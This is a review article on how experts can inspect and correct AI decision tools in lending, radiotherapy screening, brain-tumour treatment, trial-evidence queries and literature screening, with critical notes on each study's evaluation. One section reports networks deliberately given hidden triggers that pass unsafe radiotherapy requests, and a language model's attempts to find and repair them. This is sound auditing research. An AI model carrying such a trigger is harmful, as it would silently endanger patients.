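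He and his colleagues next measure how much each factor matters to the language model. They ask it to rate the chances of up to 256 hypothetical applicants, each with a different combination of factors, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They use words because language models give more consistent answers in words than in exact percentages. The ratings are still not perfectly consistent. In 7,680 comparisons, one case had all the favourable factors of the other plus at least one more, and it received an equal or higher rating 87.6% of the time.

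IDEA needs a number for "likely" before it can fit weights to these answers. But the best evidence for that number is the weights' predictions for the applicants the model rated "likely", so IDEA estimates the numbers and the weights together, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation. It takes starting values for the words from psychological research and fits a first set of weights.

Suppose the language model has rated an applicant's approval as "likely", which currently stands for 80%, and the weights give 60%. With the settings He and colleagues used, the new estimate is halfway between, at 70%. (Their full derivation takes the midpoint in log-odds, which gives nearly the same figure here.) IDEA then refits the weights to all such estimates. It also resets "likely" to the average estimate for the applicants who received that word, within limits that keep the seven words in order.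 It repeats this process until the values settle, usually after 15 to 30 rounds.

The language model reads a real applicant's file and marks each factor as favourable, unfavourable or undetermined. It then fills in the undetermined factors in 50 plausible ways, and IDEA averages the resulting probabilities.

This fitting uses no outcomes from real loans, so the weights show an expert which factors the language model treats as important in lending. Those may differ from the factors that predict repayment. On a public set of German credit cases, IDEA was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the same language model, Qwen-3-32B, when prompted to reason step by step.

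### Changing one factor and disturbing the others least

Because a weight doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability, IDEA lets experts express an edit in terms of the average marginal effect (AME) instead. This is the change in probability when a factor switches from absent to present, averaged over every combination of the other factors. With N factors, the average marginal effect of factor k is:

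AMEₖ = (1/2ᴺ⁻¹) Σ [P(k present, others fixed) − P(k absent, others fixed)]

The sum runs over the 2ᴺ⁻¹ combinations of the other factors. In the invented pneumonia program, a new shadow has effects of 22, 38, 38 and 46 percentage points across the four combinations of fever and white cell count, so its average marginal effect is 36 points. Fever and a raised white cell count each have an average effect of 17 points.

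A radiologist might want a new shadow to count three times as much as fever, instead of about twice. Many sets of weights would achieve this. IDEA looks for one that meets the requested ratio exactly and keeps the average log-odds over all combinations unchanged. Within those two conditions, it minimises the sum of the squared changes in the other factors' average effects.

In the pneumonia program, lowering the weight on fever from 1 to 0.71 and raising the baseline from −3 to −2.855 comes very close to what the expert wanted. The average effect becomes 37 points for the shadow and 12 for fever, and stays at 17 for the white cell count. But the edit slightly changes the prediction for every patient, even though the expert was thinking only about fever and shadows. The prediction falls from 73% to 70% for the man with all three findings and rises from 4.7% to 5.4% for a patient with none.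 The average also counts a rare combination of findings as much as a common one.

Removing a factor is simpler, because IDEA sets its coefficient to zero and drops any terms that pair it with other factors. In the loan example from He and colleagues, an expert removes credit history and the probability of approval rises from 21.6% to 52.3%. The log-odds rise from ln(0.216/0.784), about −1.29, to ln(0.523/0.477), about 0.09. If the applicant's other factors were all known, credit history had been lowering the log-odds by 1.38, which divides the odds of approval by about four.

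The effect of such a deletion depends on how the program codes the factor. In the example, credit history must have been lowering the total, as it would if the factor were "poor credit history". But a table of credit weights in the same paper lists "positive credit history", with a weight of +1.43. With that coding, an applicant with a poor record already gets zero for the factor, so deleting it can't help them. The table below shows both codings for two applicants who differ only in their credit history, using a weight of 1.38 and no paired terms.

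| Applicant | Before the edit | After deleting "positive history" (+1.38) | After deleting "poor history" (−1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit history | 52.3% | 21.6% | 52.3% |
| Poor credit history | 21.6% | 21.6% | 52.3% |

Both edits remove the influence of credit history, but one treats everybody as having a bad history and the other treats everybody as having a good one. GAM Changer reduces this problem by centring each curve on its average. When the physicians deleted the effect of asthma, the model gave patients with asthma an average risk.

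Deleting a factor also leaves related factors in the model. He and colleagues refitted the German credit model without each factor in turn and lost only 3.2% accuracy on average, which they attribute partly to correlated factors making up for the missing one. A bank that removed credit history for fairness would therefore still need to check whether the remaining factors disadvantaged the same people.

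### Weights compared with words

An expert could also tell a language model to ignore credit history. He et al. tested such instructions on three Qwen-3 models, using commonsense, planning and time-reasoning questions. They switched a factor on and off and measured how far the prediction moved, with and without an instruction to ignore that factor. The instruction removed between 6% and 43% of the factor's influence, depending on the model and the prompting method, and the remaining influence was statistically significant every time. When told to make one factor a certain number of times as important as another, the models missed the requested ratio by 63% to 95% on average.

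IDEA made no errors on either task, because a factor with no term in the sum can't change the sum. The results for the instructions are more informative, but they come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. He and colleagues did not give the same instructions to GPT-5.2, the strongest model in their accuracy tests.

The researchers then tested whether experts could use the weights to fix mistakes. They took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets, and had three domain experts set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero or add missing factors. These edits repaired 38 of the 100 errors. The researchers also gave equivalent feedback in words to a model prompted to reason step by step, which repaired 12.

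The gap is too wide to dismiss as chance, but the test favoured edits in several ways. It used only cases that IDEA had got wrong, and each question had two possible answers, so any edit that flipped the answer counted as a repair and no edit could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The prompted model may have made different errors, and He and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 cases it got right before the feedback. Three experts made all the edits. The datasets covered share prices, credit, common sense, planning and the order of events, and included no legal or medical cases.

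He and colleagues don't report checking whether the edits made any right answers wrong, which matters a lot if an edit stays in the model. For every 100 German credit applicants, IDEA gets about 69 right and 31 wrong. A permanent edit that repaired 38% of the errors would fix about 12. If it also made 12 of the 69 right answers wrong, or about one in six, there would be no net gain.

Many errors also come from outside the weights, when the language model misreads a factor. Such misreadings caused 31.6% of the errors analyzed with Qwen-3-32B and 58.4% with the smaller Qwen-3-4B. The smaller model, for instance, marked "thorough evaluation" as present after reading that an executive had dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data. Fixing this error means correcting the finding rather than a weight.

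Sometimes the list lacks an important factor. For the German loans, three credit analysts named nine factors and the language model named seven, six of which matched the analysts'. The model missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. Adding these three factors raised accuracy by 2.3%.

### Language models that edit clinical networks

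A physician who opened the weights file of an ordinary neural network would see only columns of unlabeled numbers. Two studies from November 2026 tested whether a language model could read and repair small clinical networks for an expert.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight inputs and sends the request either to automated planning or to a physicist. A written protocol of four rules determines the right answer. One rule sends a request to a physicist if the requested dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

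The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule had applied during training only when another rule applied too, so a network could get the training cases right without learning it. Three networks learned a threshold for the spinal cord that was wrong by 3 gray, a unit of radiation dose. Another three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of target volumes in which they passed requests that a physicist should have seen. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and the weights but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of these 18 networks. The two it missed both had hidden triggers.

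Claude repaired the spinal cord threshold in each of the three networks by changing only one to three constants. Each constant, b, belongs to a unit in the network's first layer, which switches on when its weighted inputs plus b exceed zero. If the unit multiplies the shortfall in the cord limit, measured in tens of gray, by a weight w, it switches on at a shortfall of −10b/w gray. With invented values of w = 2 and b = −0.54, that is 2.7 gray. Changing b to 0 makes the unit respond to any shortfall.

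It repaired all 16 flaws it had named, changing a median of three of the 433 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat also tested each repaired network on about 420,000 requests and counted the right decisions that the edit had made wrong, a check missing from the IDEA study. Fourteen repairs caused no new errors, and the other two caused 2 and 18, all of them requests sent to a physicist unnecessarily.

Claude was much less reliable when nothing was wrong. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third only when the researchers demanded a verdict after 45 minutes, and it called that verdict tentative. It never reached a verdict on the fourth. In the fifth, it reported a nonexistent fault, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. On one of the networks with a trigger, a forced answer led to an edit that made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, all on requests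 that a physicist should have seen.

Some successful repairs stopped working when the number format changed. Claude had written weights of 100,000 or more into several networks, and when the researchers ran these networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for faster computation, they sent every request to automated planning. A hospital would have to test a repaired network in the number format it uses in the clinic.

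A simpler method, fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled by the protocol, also repaired all 18 networks, including those with triggers, and took about three seconds. It made a median of three correct decisions wrong but changed nearly every parameter, whereas a physicist can read and check a change to three parameters. Running the networks against the protocol was enough to detect the flaws, and took 0.4 seconds for all of them. That works because the protocol gives the right answer to any request, which no written rule can do for most diagnoses.

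In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) chose a task without such rules: predicting death within a month of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They simulated the patients, so they knew the true risks. They trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate what happens when families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for these women were 1.6 too low, so the predicted odds were about a fifth of the true odds.

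GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found the affected group in all six runs in which it could carry out calculations. It did just as well in the three runs where it was given only the network's predictions as in the three where it had the weights. With the weights but no calculator, it found the group in two of three runs and put the age boundary at 70. In separate tests without a calculator, Astra reliably found planted relationships in networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it often missed one that involved two inputs.

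Repair was Astra's weakest task. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds for these women by exactly 1.6 and leave everybody else unchanged. The network's output varies smoothly with age, so it can't produce a sharp step at 65. In all three runs without a calculator or a stated tolerance, Astra added 0.8 for every patient. This minimizes the largest error for any one patient, but it more than doubles the predicted odds of death for everyone outside the group. Astra improved when given a calculator and a stated tolerance, but a short script written by the researchers still did slightly better.

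| Repair method | Change for women farmers over 65 (target +1.6) | Average change for everyone else (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, no calculator or tolerance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Astra, with calculator and tolerance | 1.48 to 1.49 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| Script that turns one unit into a switch for the group | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.20 | 0.10 |

A change of 0.2 would move a patient with a 20% risk of death by about three percentage points. Astra's better repair corrected most of the error for the women, who made up about 4% of the patients, but it also shifted the predictions for the other 96%. In a readable sum like IDEA's, an engineer could add a factor for women farmers over 65 with a weight of 1.6, and nobody else's prediction would change. Someone would still have to find out that these women were dying at home, because a low predicted risk for a group can be correct.

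## Contesting a treatment recommendation for brain tumours

In ArgEval, a system that Dejl and colleagues released in March 2026, experts edit the reasons for and against a treatment instead of the weights in a sum. Each reason has a condition, so changing a reason affects only the patients who meet its condition.

Dejl and colleagues tried ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour with a poor prognosis.

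### From guidelines to a graph of arguments

The researchers started with four clinical guidelines from European, British and American medical bodies, split into 67 short passages. A language model extracted 179 treatments from these passages. The researchers kept nine single treatments that appeared in at least three of the guidelines, including surgery, two courses of radiotherapy and the chemotherapy drug temozolomide.

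For each treatment, the language model then builds an argument graph, which researchers call a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. The argument at the top, called the root, is that the patient should have the treatment. Every other argument supports or attacks either the root or an argument directly below the root. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the program considers any arguments for or against it.

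The model writes the arguments from the guideline passages that mention the treatment. In some versions it also follows three questions that the researchers drew up with a specialist: whether the patient is free of contraindications, whether the guidelines establish a net benefit, and whether a better alternative would rule the treatment out. ArgEval gets the base scores by asking the model for a number. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) found that this method worked better than considerably more complex ones for checking factual claims.

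Finally, the model writes each argument's condition in a form that ordinary software can check. One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves an "eloquent" structure, meaning a part of the brain that controls a function such as speech or movement. It also applies if the patient's Karnofsky score, a rating from 0 to 100 of how well someone manages daily life, is below 50.

All this happens before the program receives a patient's description. When one arrives, the language model extracts the facts that the conditions refer to. Ordinary code then removes every argument whose condition fails, along with any arguments beneath it, and scores the treatment using the arguments that remain.

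### How the program scores a treatment

The scoring rule is called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It works from the bottom of the graph up. An argument with nothing beneath it keeps its base score. For any other argument, with base score b, the program takes three steps:

1. It combines the strengths of the supporters, s₁, s₂ and so on, into S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…
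2. It combines the strengths of the attackers into A in the same way.
3. If S is larger, it raises the score to b + (1 − b)(S − A). If A is larger, it lowers the score to b − b(A − S). If they are equal, the score stays at b.

Suppose a course of radiotherapy has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument with a strength of 0.7 and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.4. Its final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. In this example, the program recommends a treatment if its final score is above 0.5. An oncologist who finds the supporting argument too strong and the attacking argument too weak lowers the first to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.6. The final score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the program no longer recommends the treatment.

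The rule treats arguments as independent, just as a weighted sum treats findings. If the language model generates the same supporting argument twice in different words, each scored 0.7, the combined support rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and the treatment's score rises from 0.65 to about 0.76. A doctor checking a graph therefore has to look for repeated arguments as well as wrong ones.

### Argument graphs for a single case

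ArgEval builds on argumentative language models, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues designed to judge whether a claim is true (*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, 2024). The model writes a new graph for each claim, with one argument for it, one against it, and sometimes a further pair beneath each of those. In one example, the model gave an attacking argument a base score of 0.9, and the program wrongly classed the claim as false. The argument's reasoning was faulty, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the answer to true.

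*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts this design into a web application. Users can move a slider to change a base score, press a button to add an argument, or type their objection into a chat. The application handles one user and one yes-or-no question at a time. Corrections apply only to the current claim. The model writes a new graph for the next one, and the same faulty argument can reappear there with a score of 0.9.

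Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument in favour or raising its base score never lowers the final score, and adding an argument against or raising its base score never raises the final score. But a correction may have no effect. For instance, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, S is 1 whatever the other supporters contribute. The proof also doesn't show that corrections improve accuracy, since it applies equally to mistaken ones.

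Building the graph can reduce accuracy. On 500 claims adapted from medical exam questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and between 74% and 83% of the time with the graphs, depending on the version. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) repeated the comparison in November 2026 with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six collections of debates and discussions. Direct answers were right in 74.4% of cases and argumentative language models in 65.7%. Their own method, which builds the arguments around what the speakers said, reached 78.4%. They did not test ArgEval.

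### A test on 360 generated patients

Dejl and colleagues used invented patients instead of real patient records. They combined four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, two sexes and three possible results of a test on the tumour's MGMT gene, which helps predict whether chemotherapy will work. A language model turned each of the 360 combinations into a short patient description. The researchers then used a set of rules, which an oncologist helped to write and reviewed, to label each of the nine treatments "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, making 3,240 labels.

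The researchers compared ArgEval with two other methods. In one, a language model scored each treatment directly from the guideline passages and the patient's description. In the other, an argumentative language model adapted to the nine treatments generated a new graph for every patient and treatment.

One measure is how often a score fell in the right band for its label: 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". Another is a ranking score, which is 1 when the program puts the treatments in the right order and falls most for mistakes near the top. The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The last column shows the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated.

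| Method | Label match rate | Ranking score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 6.59 million |
| New graph for each patient | 0.8676 | 0.9629 | 19.89 million |
| ArgEval before correction | 0.8009 | 0.9654 | 0.62 million |
| ArgEval after correction | 0.8784 | 0.9775 | not reported |

ArgEval takes little compute to run because it draws its arguments from the guidelines only once. But a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient, and the quality of the graphs varied widely. Across eight versions of ArgEval on each of two language models, the label match rate before any correction ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

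The versions in which the language model also set the root's base score did particularly badly. A treatment with a base score of 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the attackers outweigh the supporters by more than 0.44, and the model set the base score before it had any information about the patient. In Han and colleagues' method, using an estimated base score raised accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4%, but the estimate came from a model that took the whole debate as input.

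### Two changes prompted by one patient

For the correction experiment, the researchers deliberately chose a version with middling results and examined its output for one patient, an elderly person in good general condition with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. ArgEval correctly recommended the shorter course of radiotherapy, 40 gray in 15 sessions. But it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and the longer course of 60 gray in 30 sessions, above temozolomide.

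The graph for the longer course included two attacking arguments with the right objection, that elderly patients usually do better with the shorter course. But four supporting arguments, that the longer course suits patients in good condition, outweighed them. The researchers raised the attacking arguments' base scores slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the treatment's score was just below 0.5.

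Surgery needed a different correction because its arguments and their conditions were right, but the language model had not recognized that a tumour in the thalamus met the conditions for the arguments against operating. The researchers left the base scores alone and rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts that the model extracts, which changed how it reads every patient's description.

After both changes, the label match rate on all 360 patients rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a net gain of 251 matching labels, from 2,595 to 2,846. The ranking score rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775. The corrected version matched only three more labels than the language model alone.

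The gain shows that a correction prompted by one patient can improve recommendations for others, but the test made this easy. The data included only three tumour locations, so 120 of the 360 patients had a tumour in the thalamus, and half of the patients were 75 or 85 years old. Each patient also had a counterpart who differed only in sex, which has no bearing on these treatments. The test used no held-out cases, and the 360 included the patient who prompted the changes. Real patients vary in many more ways, so one correction would probably help a smaller share of them.

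The overlapping bands also make it easier for a score to match its label. A score of 0.49 counts as a match for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended", and the edit to the longer course was designed to put the score just below 0.5. If the bands include their limits, a program that scored every treatment at exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. The improvement in the ranking score is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the bands.

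The researchers chose the patient and the version, and they knew the correct labels when they made the edits. They report one such experiment and give only the overall totals, so some labels that matched before may have stopped matching. An oncologist who doesn't know the correct labels might choose worse edits, and no trial with clinicians has tested this. In law, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that argument graphs are suitable because legal conclusions are always open to challenge, but they list testing in courts as future work.

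### How a mistaken correction would spread

A mistaken edit would affect later patients just as a good one would. Suppose an oncologist is treating a fit 50-year-old who lives far from the hospital and cannot attend 30 sessions of radiotherapy. The program scores the longer course at 0.65, as in the earlier example. She lowers the supporting argument from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises the attacking argument from 0.4 to 0.6, and the score falls to 0.45. That is the right result for her patient, but the program also stops recommending the longer course for every other patient to whom those two arguments apply, and most of them can travel.

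She could instead add a new attacking argument, with a base score of 0.6, that applies only to patients who cannot attend 30 sessions. For her patient, the two attacking arguments would have a combined strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, which outweighs the support of 0.7 and lowers the score to 0.47. Other patients' scores would stay at 0.65. For the new condition to work, she would also have to add travel problems to the list of facts the program looks for in patients' descriptions.

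*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes the same danger with building equipment, where a wrong label on one air-handling unit can spread to a whole group of buildings when somebody copies the settings to other units of the same model. In the workflow the paper proposes, a reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments before the system commits to a decision. The system keeps rejected arguments and stores every edit with the scores before and after it, so an auditor can recalculate the result later. A separate check controls which verified decisions can serve as precedents. If a hospital used a similar check, the oncologist's edit could help her own patient immediately but would affect other patients only after a second review.

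### Working backwards from the desired answer

Dejl and colleagues found their new base scores by hand. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for software to calculate what to change. Each link in the graph has a weight between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies an argument's strength by this weight before counting it. An expert can then accept that an argument is true but reduce its effect on the conclusion. The expert gives the software a desired final score, and it looks for link weights that produce that score.

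In the radiotherapy example, both links start with a weight of 1 and the score is 0.65. Setting the attacker's weight to 0 would raise the score to 0.85, and setting the supporter's to 0 would lower it to 0.30. Yin and colleagues prove that the weights can produce any score between these limits. To reach 0.45, their algorithm raises each weight slightly in turn and measures the effect on the score. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects to move the score towards the target, repeating the process until the score is within 0.01 of it. The attacker's weight is already at its maximum, so the supporter's weight falls to about 0.43. The supporter then contributes 0.43 × 0.7, or about 0.3, against the attacker's 0.4, which gives a score of 0.45.

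Sometimes no set of link weights can produce the answer a user wants. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a user wants to lower a film's score from 0.827 to 0.3. Based on the strengths they report, ignoring both supporting arguments and giving the one attacking argument full weight would lower it only to about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change a base score or add an argument.

The algorithm reached its target in every randomly generated graph the researchers tried, but they had set each target halfway between the two limits, where a solution always exists. They did not test the algorithm with users. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a task closer to ranking treatments, which is to find changes to base scores, ideally as small as possible, that put a set of arguments in a desired order. The search often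 succeeded on small layered graphs.

Neither method checks whether the answer the expert wants is correct, or how the new numbers would affect other patients. IDEA at least limits how much an edit disturbs the other factors. Yin and colleagues leave to future work how to find one set of weights that gives the desired scores in several cases at once. A hospital would need a solution to that problem before letting software adjust a graph used for all its patients.

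## Turning corrections into stored rules for cancer-trial questions

FD-SCoPE turns experts' corrections into short programs and tests each program before reusing it. Researchers at Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic released FD-SCoPE in October 2026. It answers clinicians' questions about a table of 159 records from trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that block signals holding back the immune system. The table has 32 fields, such as the drug, the cancer type and the comparison treatment.

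Some questions require a fact that the table implies but doesn't contain. For example, a record may name the drug nivolumab without stating that it targets the protein PD-1. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* explains that FD-SCoPE handles such a question in two steps. A language model first writes a database query that selects the relevant trials, and the system then derives the missing value for each one.

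A clinician can check a derived value against the text beside it, but can't do this for a trial the answer leaves out. When the researchers let the language model pick the trials, the share of questions with every derived value right dropped from 66.8% to 37.8%.

### From a wrong value to a stored program

In an invented example, a clinician asks which platinum drug each lung cancer trial used. For the regimen "pembrolizumab + pemetrexed + carboplatin", the system answers "pemetrexed, carboplatin". Pemetrexed contains no platinum, so she changes the answer to "carboplatin". She corrects the answers for ten different regimens in all.

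FD-SCoPE groups these corrections by the type of question, which the researchers call a family, and by the field that the values come from. It then asks the language model for a single line of Python that reproduces them. With v standing for the text of the regimen, the line might be:

`"carboplatin" if "carboplatin" in v.lower() else "cisplatin" if "cisplatin" in v.lower() else None`

The language model also writes a one-sentence summary that a clinician can check without knowing Python.

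If there are at least six distinct values, the system sets aside 30% of them for validation, and the language model works from the rest. The system accepts a program only if it reproduces at least 90% of the values in each group, and allows four attempts. With ten regimens, the model works from seven and the system sets aside three. All ten must match, because a single miss in either group would put that group below 90%.

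FD-SCoPE stores each accepted program in a program bank. When someone later asks a question from the same family that uses the same field, FD-SCoPE runs the stored program instead of calling the language model for each value. The correction is therefore global, although the language model hasn't changed.

Validation can't cover wording that never came up in the corrections. *SCOPE* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, includes an example of a regimen written only as "Pembrolizumab+Platinum". The program above would return nothing for it.

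The system also writes some programs without using corrections. It accepts these if they agree with the language model on at least 85% of up to six sample rows, so it will accept a program that repeats a mistake the model makes consistently. Removing these programs made almost no difference to accuracy.

The paper calls expert approval of learned rules a required step. But in its method, once a program learned from corrections passes validation, it enters the bank already marked as approved.

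### A test on 1,201 other questions

The researchers had 1,500 questions that required derived values. They used 299 for corrections and held out the other 1,201. No clinician took part. Instead, the researchers simulated the corrections by giving the system the reference answers to the 299 questions. The system used those answers to produce 24 programs and 72 stored queries for selecting trials.

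Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that the system returned). F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is precision and r is recall. A system with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of about 62%, which is closer to the lower of the two.

| Measure on the held-out questions | Before corrections | After corrections |
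|---|---|---|
| F1 for derived values | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| F1 for derived values, exact wording required | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| Questions with every derived value right | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| F1 for selecting trials | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The 72 stored queries did not improve trial selection, so the whole gain came from deriving values. The gain was larger under exact wording, which suggests that the programs also learned the labels used in the reference answers.

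The held-out questions were new but covered the same 159 records, so a program could do well by repeating a value it had already seen. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. With corrections from all the trials, it was 91.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having seen the trials being tested. However, both halves came from the same table and used the same drug names and abbreviations.

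The simulated corrections also suited the method unusually well, because the researchers had produced the reference answers by applying a fixed function to each record. The simulated expert was in effect a program that FD-SCoPE had to rediscover. Real clinicians may disagree about how to classify an endpoint, and if their corrections are too inconsistent for any program to match 90% of them, the system learns no rule.

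### Uneven gains and one harmful rule

Ten of the 31 question families improved by more than one percentage point, 20 changed by less than one point, and one collapsed.

| Question family | Held-out questions | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing schedule | 31 | 21.0% | 93.1% |
| Main chemotherapy drugs | 31 | 13.9% | 66.1% |
| Platinum drug | 31 | 56.0% | 88.8% |
| Type of primary endpoint | 54 | 62.1% | 91.5% |
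| Drug's target class | 46 | 87.9% | 89.6% |
| Role of an endpoint | 46 | 0% | 0% |
| Anti-VEGF drugs | 17 | 100% | 5.9% |

The six families that improved most contain 210 questions and account for more than the whole net gain. Of the 20 families that barely changed, 15 were already above 90%. The questions about an endpoint's role don't specify which endpoint field they refer to, and correcting an answer can't fix that ambiguity.

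Anti-VEGF drugs restrict the growth of blood vessels that feed a tumour. FD-SCoPE answered all 17 questions about them correctly before the corrections, but afterwards it reused a rule from a neighbouring family. That one mistake lowered the average F1 over all held-out questions by about 1.3 points.

Validation couldn't catch this error because the rule could be perfectly accurate within its own family. Rerunning old questions after adding each rule might have revealed it. The researchers had put about a fifth of every family into the correction set, so they probably had around four anti-VEGF questions with known answers.

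An earlier system from the group, *FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026), applies corrections more broadly. It lets clinicians accept, modify or reject a database query, and stores the approved version as an example for later questions. The system then makes variants of that query, for instance by changing "equal to" to "at least", and keeps those that run and return at least one record. A second language model writes a question to go with each variant. A wrong query can easily return a record, so one wrongly approved query could produce several bad examples. The FD-SCoPE experiments did not use this feature.

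### Training on experts' written corrections

Judging whether a study belongs in a medical review is harder to do with a line of Python than finding "carboplatin" in a regimen. To screen studies for a review, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, fine-tuned a language model on experts' written corrections. Their review, also from October 2026, covers methods for establishing causes of death, including verbal autopsy, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms. Screeners read titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. A study must deal with what people died of, so one that only predicts who will die doesn't qualify.

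A language model with 32 billion parameters first screened 3,833 training articles without access to the experts' decisions, and wrote out its reasoning for each. Its decisions differed from the experts' on 1,346 articles. For each of these, an expert wrote a note on what was wrong with the model's reasoning. In 114 cases, the review also changed the original screening decision.

Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters. For each disagreement, it learned to produce the larger model's faulty reasoning, followed by the expert's note and the right decision. For the other articles, it learned to produce the larger model's reasoning and decision unchanged. The test used 1,000 held-out articles, of which 166 were eligible.

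| Model | Eligible studies found | Ineligible studies let through | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' decisions alone | 151 | 106 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the larger model's uncorrected reasoning and decisions | 160 | 325 | 0.492 |
| CARF with 100 notes | 153 | 108 | 0.717 |
| CARF with 500 notes | 160 | 137 | 0.691 |
| CARF with all 1,346 notes | 160 | 119 | 0.719 |
| Claude Sonnet-5 without extra training | 153 | 117 | 0.702 |

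CARF found nine more eligible studies than the model trained on decisions alone. This matters in screening because a later reader can discard an ineligible study but never sees one the model excluded. But the difference in F1 is tiny, and the researchers trained each model only once.

It is also hard to tell how much the experts' notes contributed. The model trained on uncorrected reasoning is a poor comparison because it also learned the larger model's decisions, which conflicted with the experts' on 35% of the articles. The version with 100 notes is a better comparison because it learned from the experts' decision on every article and lacked only the other 1,246 notes. With those notes added, the model found seven more eligible studies but also accepted 11 more ineligible ones.

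In an earlier attempt, the researchers gave the larger model the right decision and asked it to explain that decision. A small model trained on these explanations, with expert notes on only 66 articles, found 159 eligible studies but wrongly accepted 178 ineligible ones. They suspect the larger model reasoned backwards from the answer.

The notes also led the model to recheck the evidence on some studies it had leaned towards including. It rechecked 271 ineligible articles and wrongly included only three. But it also rechecked 11 eligible studies and wrongly excluded four, which made up four of its six misses. Most of the experts' notes had overturned an inclusion, so the model had learned that rechecking usually ends in exclusion. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding notes that confirm correct inclusions.

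### Feedback that spreads too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model applies feedback where it doesn't belong. They used 100 pieces of feedback, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss, that were each meant only for certain situations. When they put the feedback in the prompt and told the model to apply it only where relevant, the model scored 0.677 out of 1 for following it in the right situations. But its behaviour also shifted by 0.503 in other situations, where the ideal is zero.

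Their remedy, called C3PO, uses three groups of requests. A strong language model writes the first group, where the feedback applies, and the second, where the requests look similar but the feedback doesn't apply. The third group comes from an existing dataset and has nothing to do with the feedback. Consider the doctor who wants a raised white cell count to matter less in patients taking steroids. The first group would contain such patients, and the second would contain patients with the same count who take no steroids. Training minimises

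L = L_prefer(applies) + λ₁ L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ L_keep(similar)

The first term rewards the model for preferring an answer that follows the feedback over its original answer. The other two reward it for keeping its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. C3PO cut the unwanted shift to 0.150, but the score for following the feedback also fell, to 0.563. Training with the first term alone left the unwanted shift at 0.517. The tests used a small model from 2023, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current systems.

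Newer methods learn more directly from people's comments. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on pairs of responses and comments without first reducing each comment to a score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. For each token in the model's original reply, they compare the probability the model gives it with and without that message in its context. Training then makes a token more likely if the message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

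A model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five benchmark scores after training on 14,000 real conversations. One with 4 billion lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding tasks. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they wouldn't show whether a model had applied a particular complaint to the wrong cases. The complaint itself may also be mistaken, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too.

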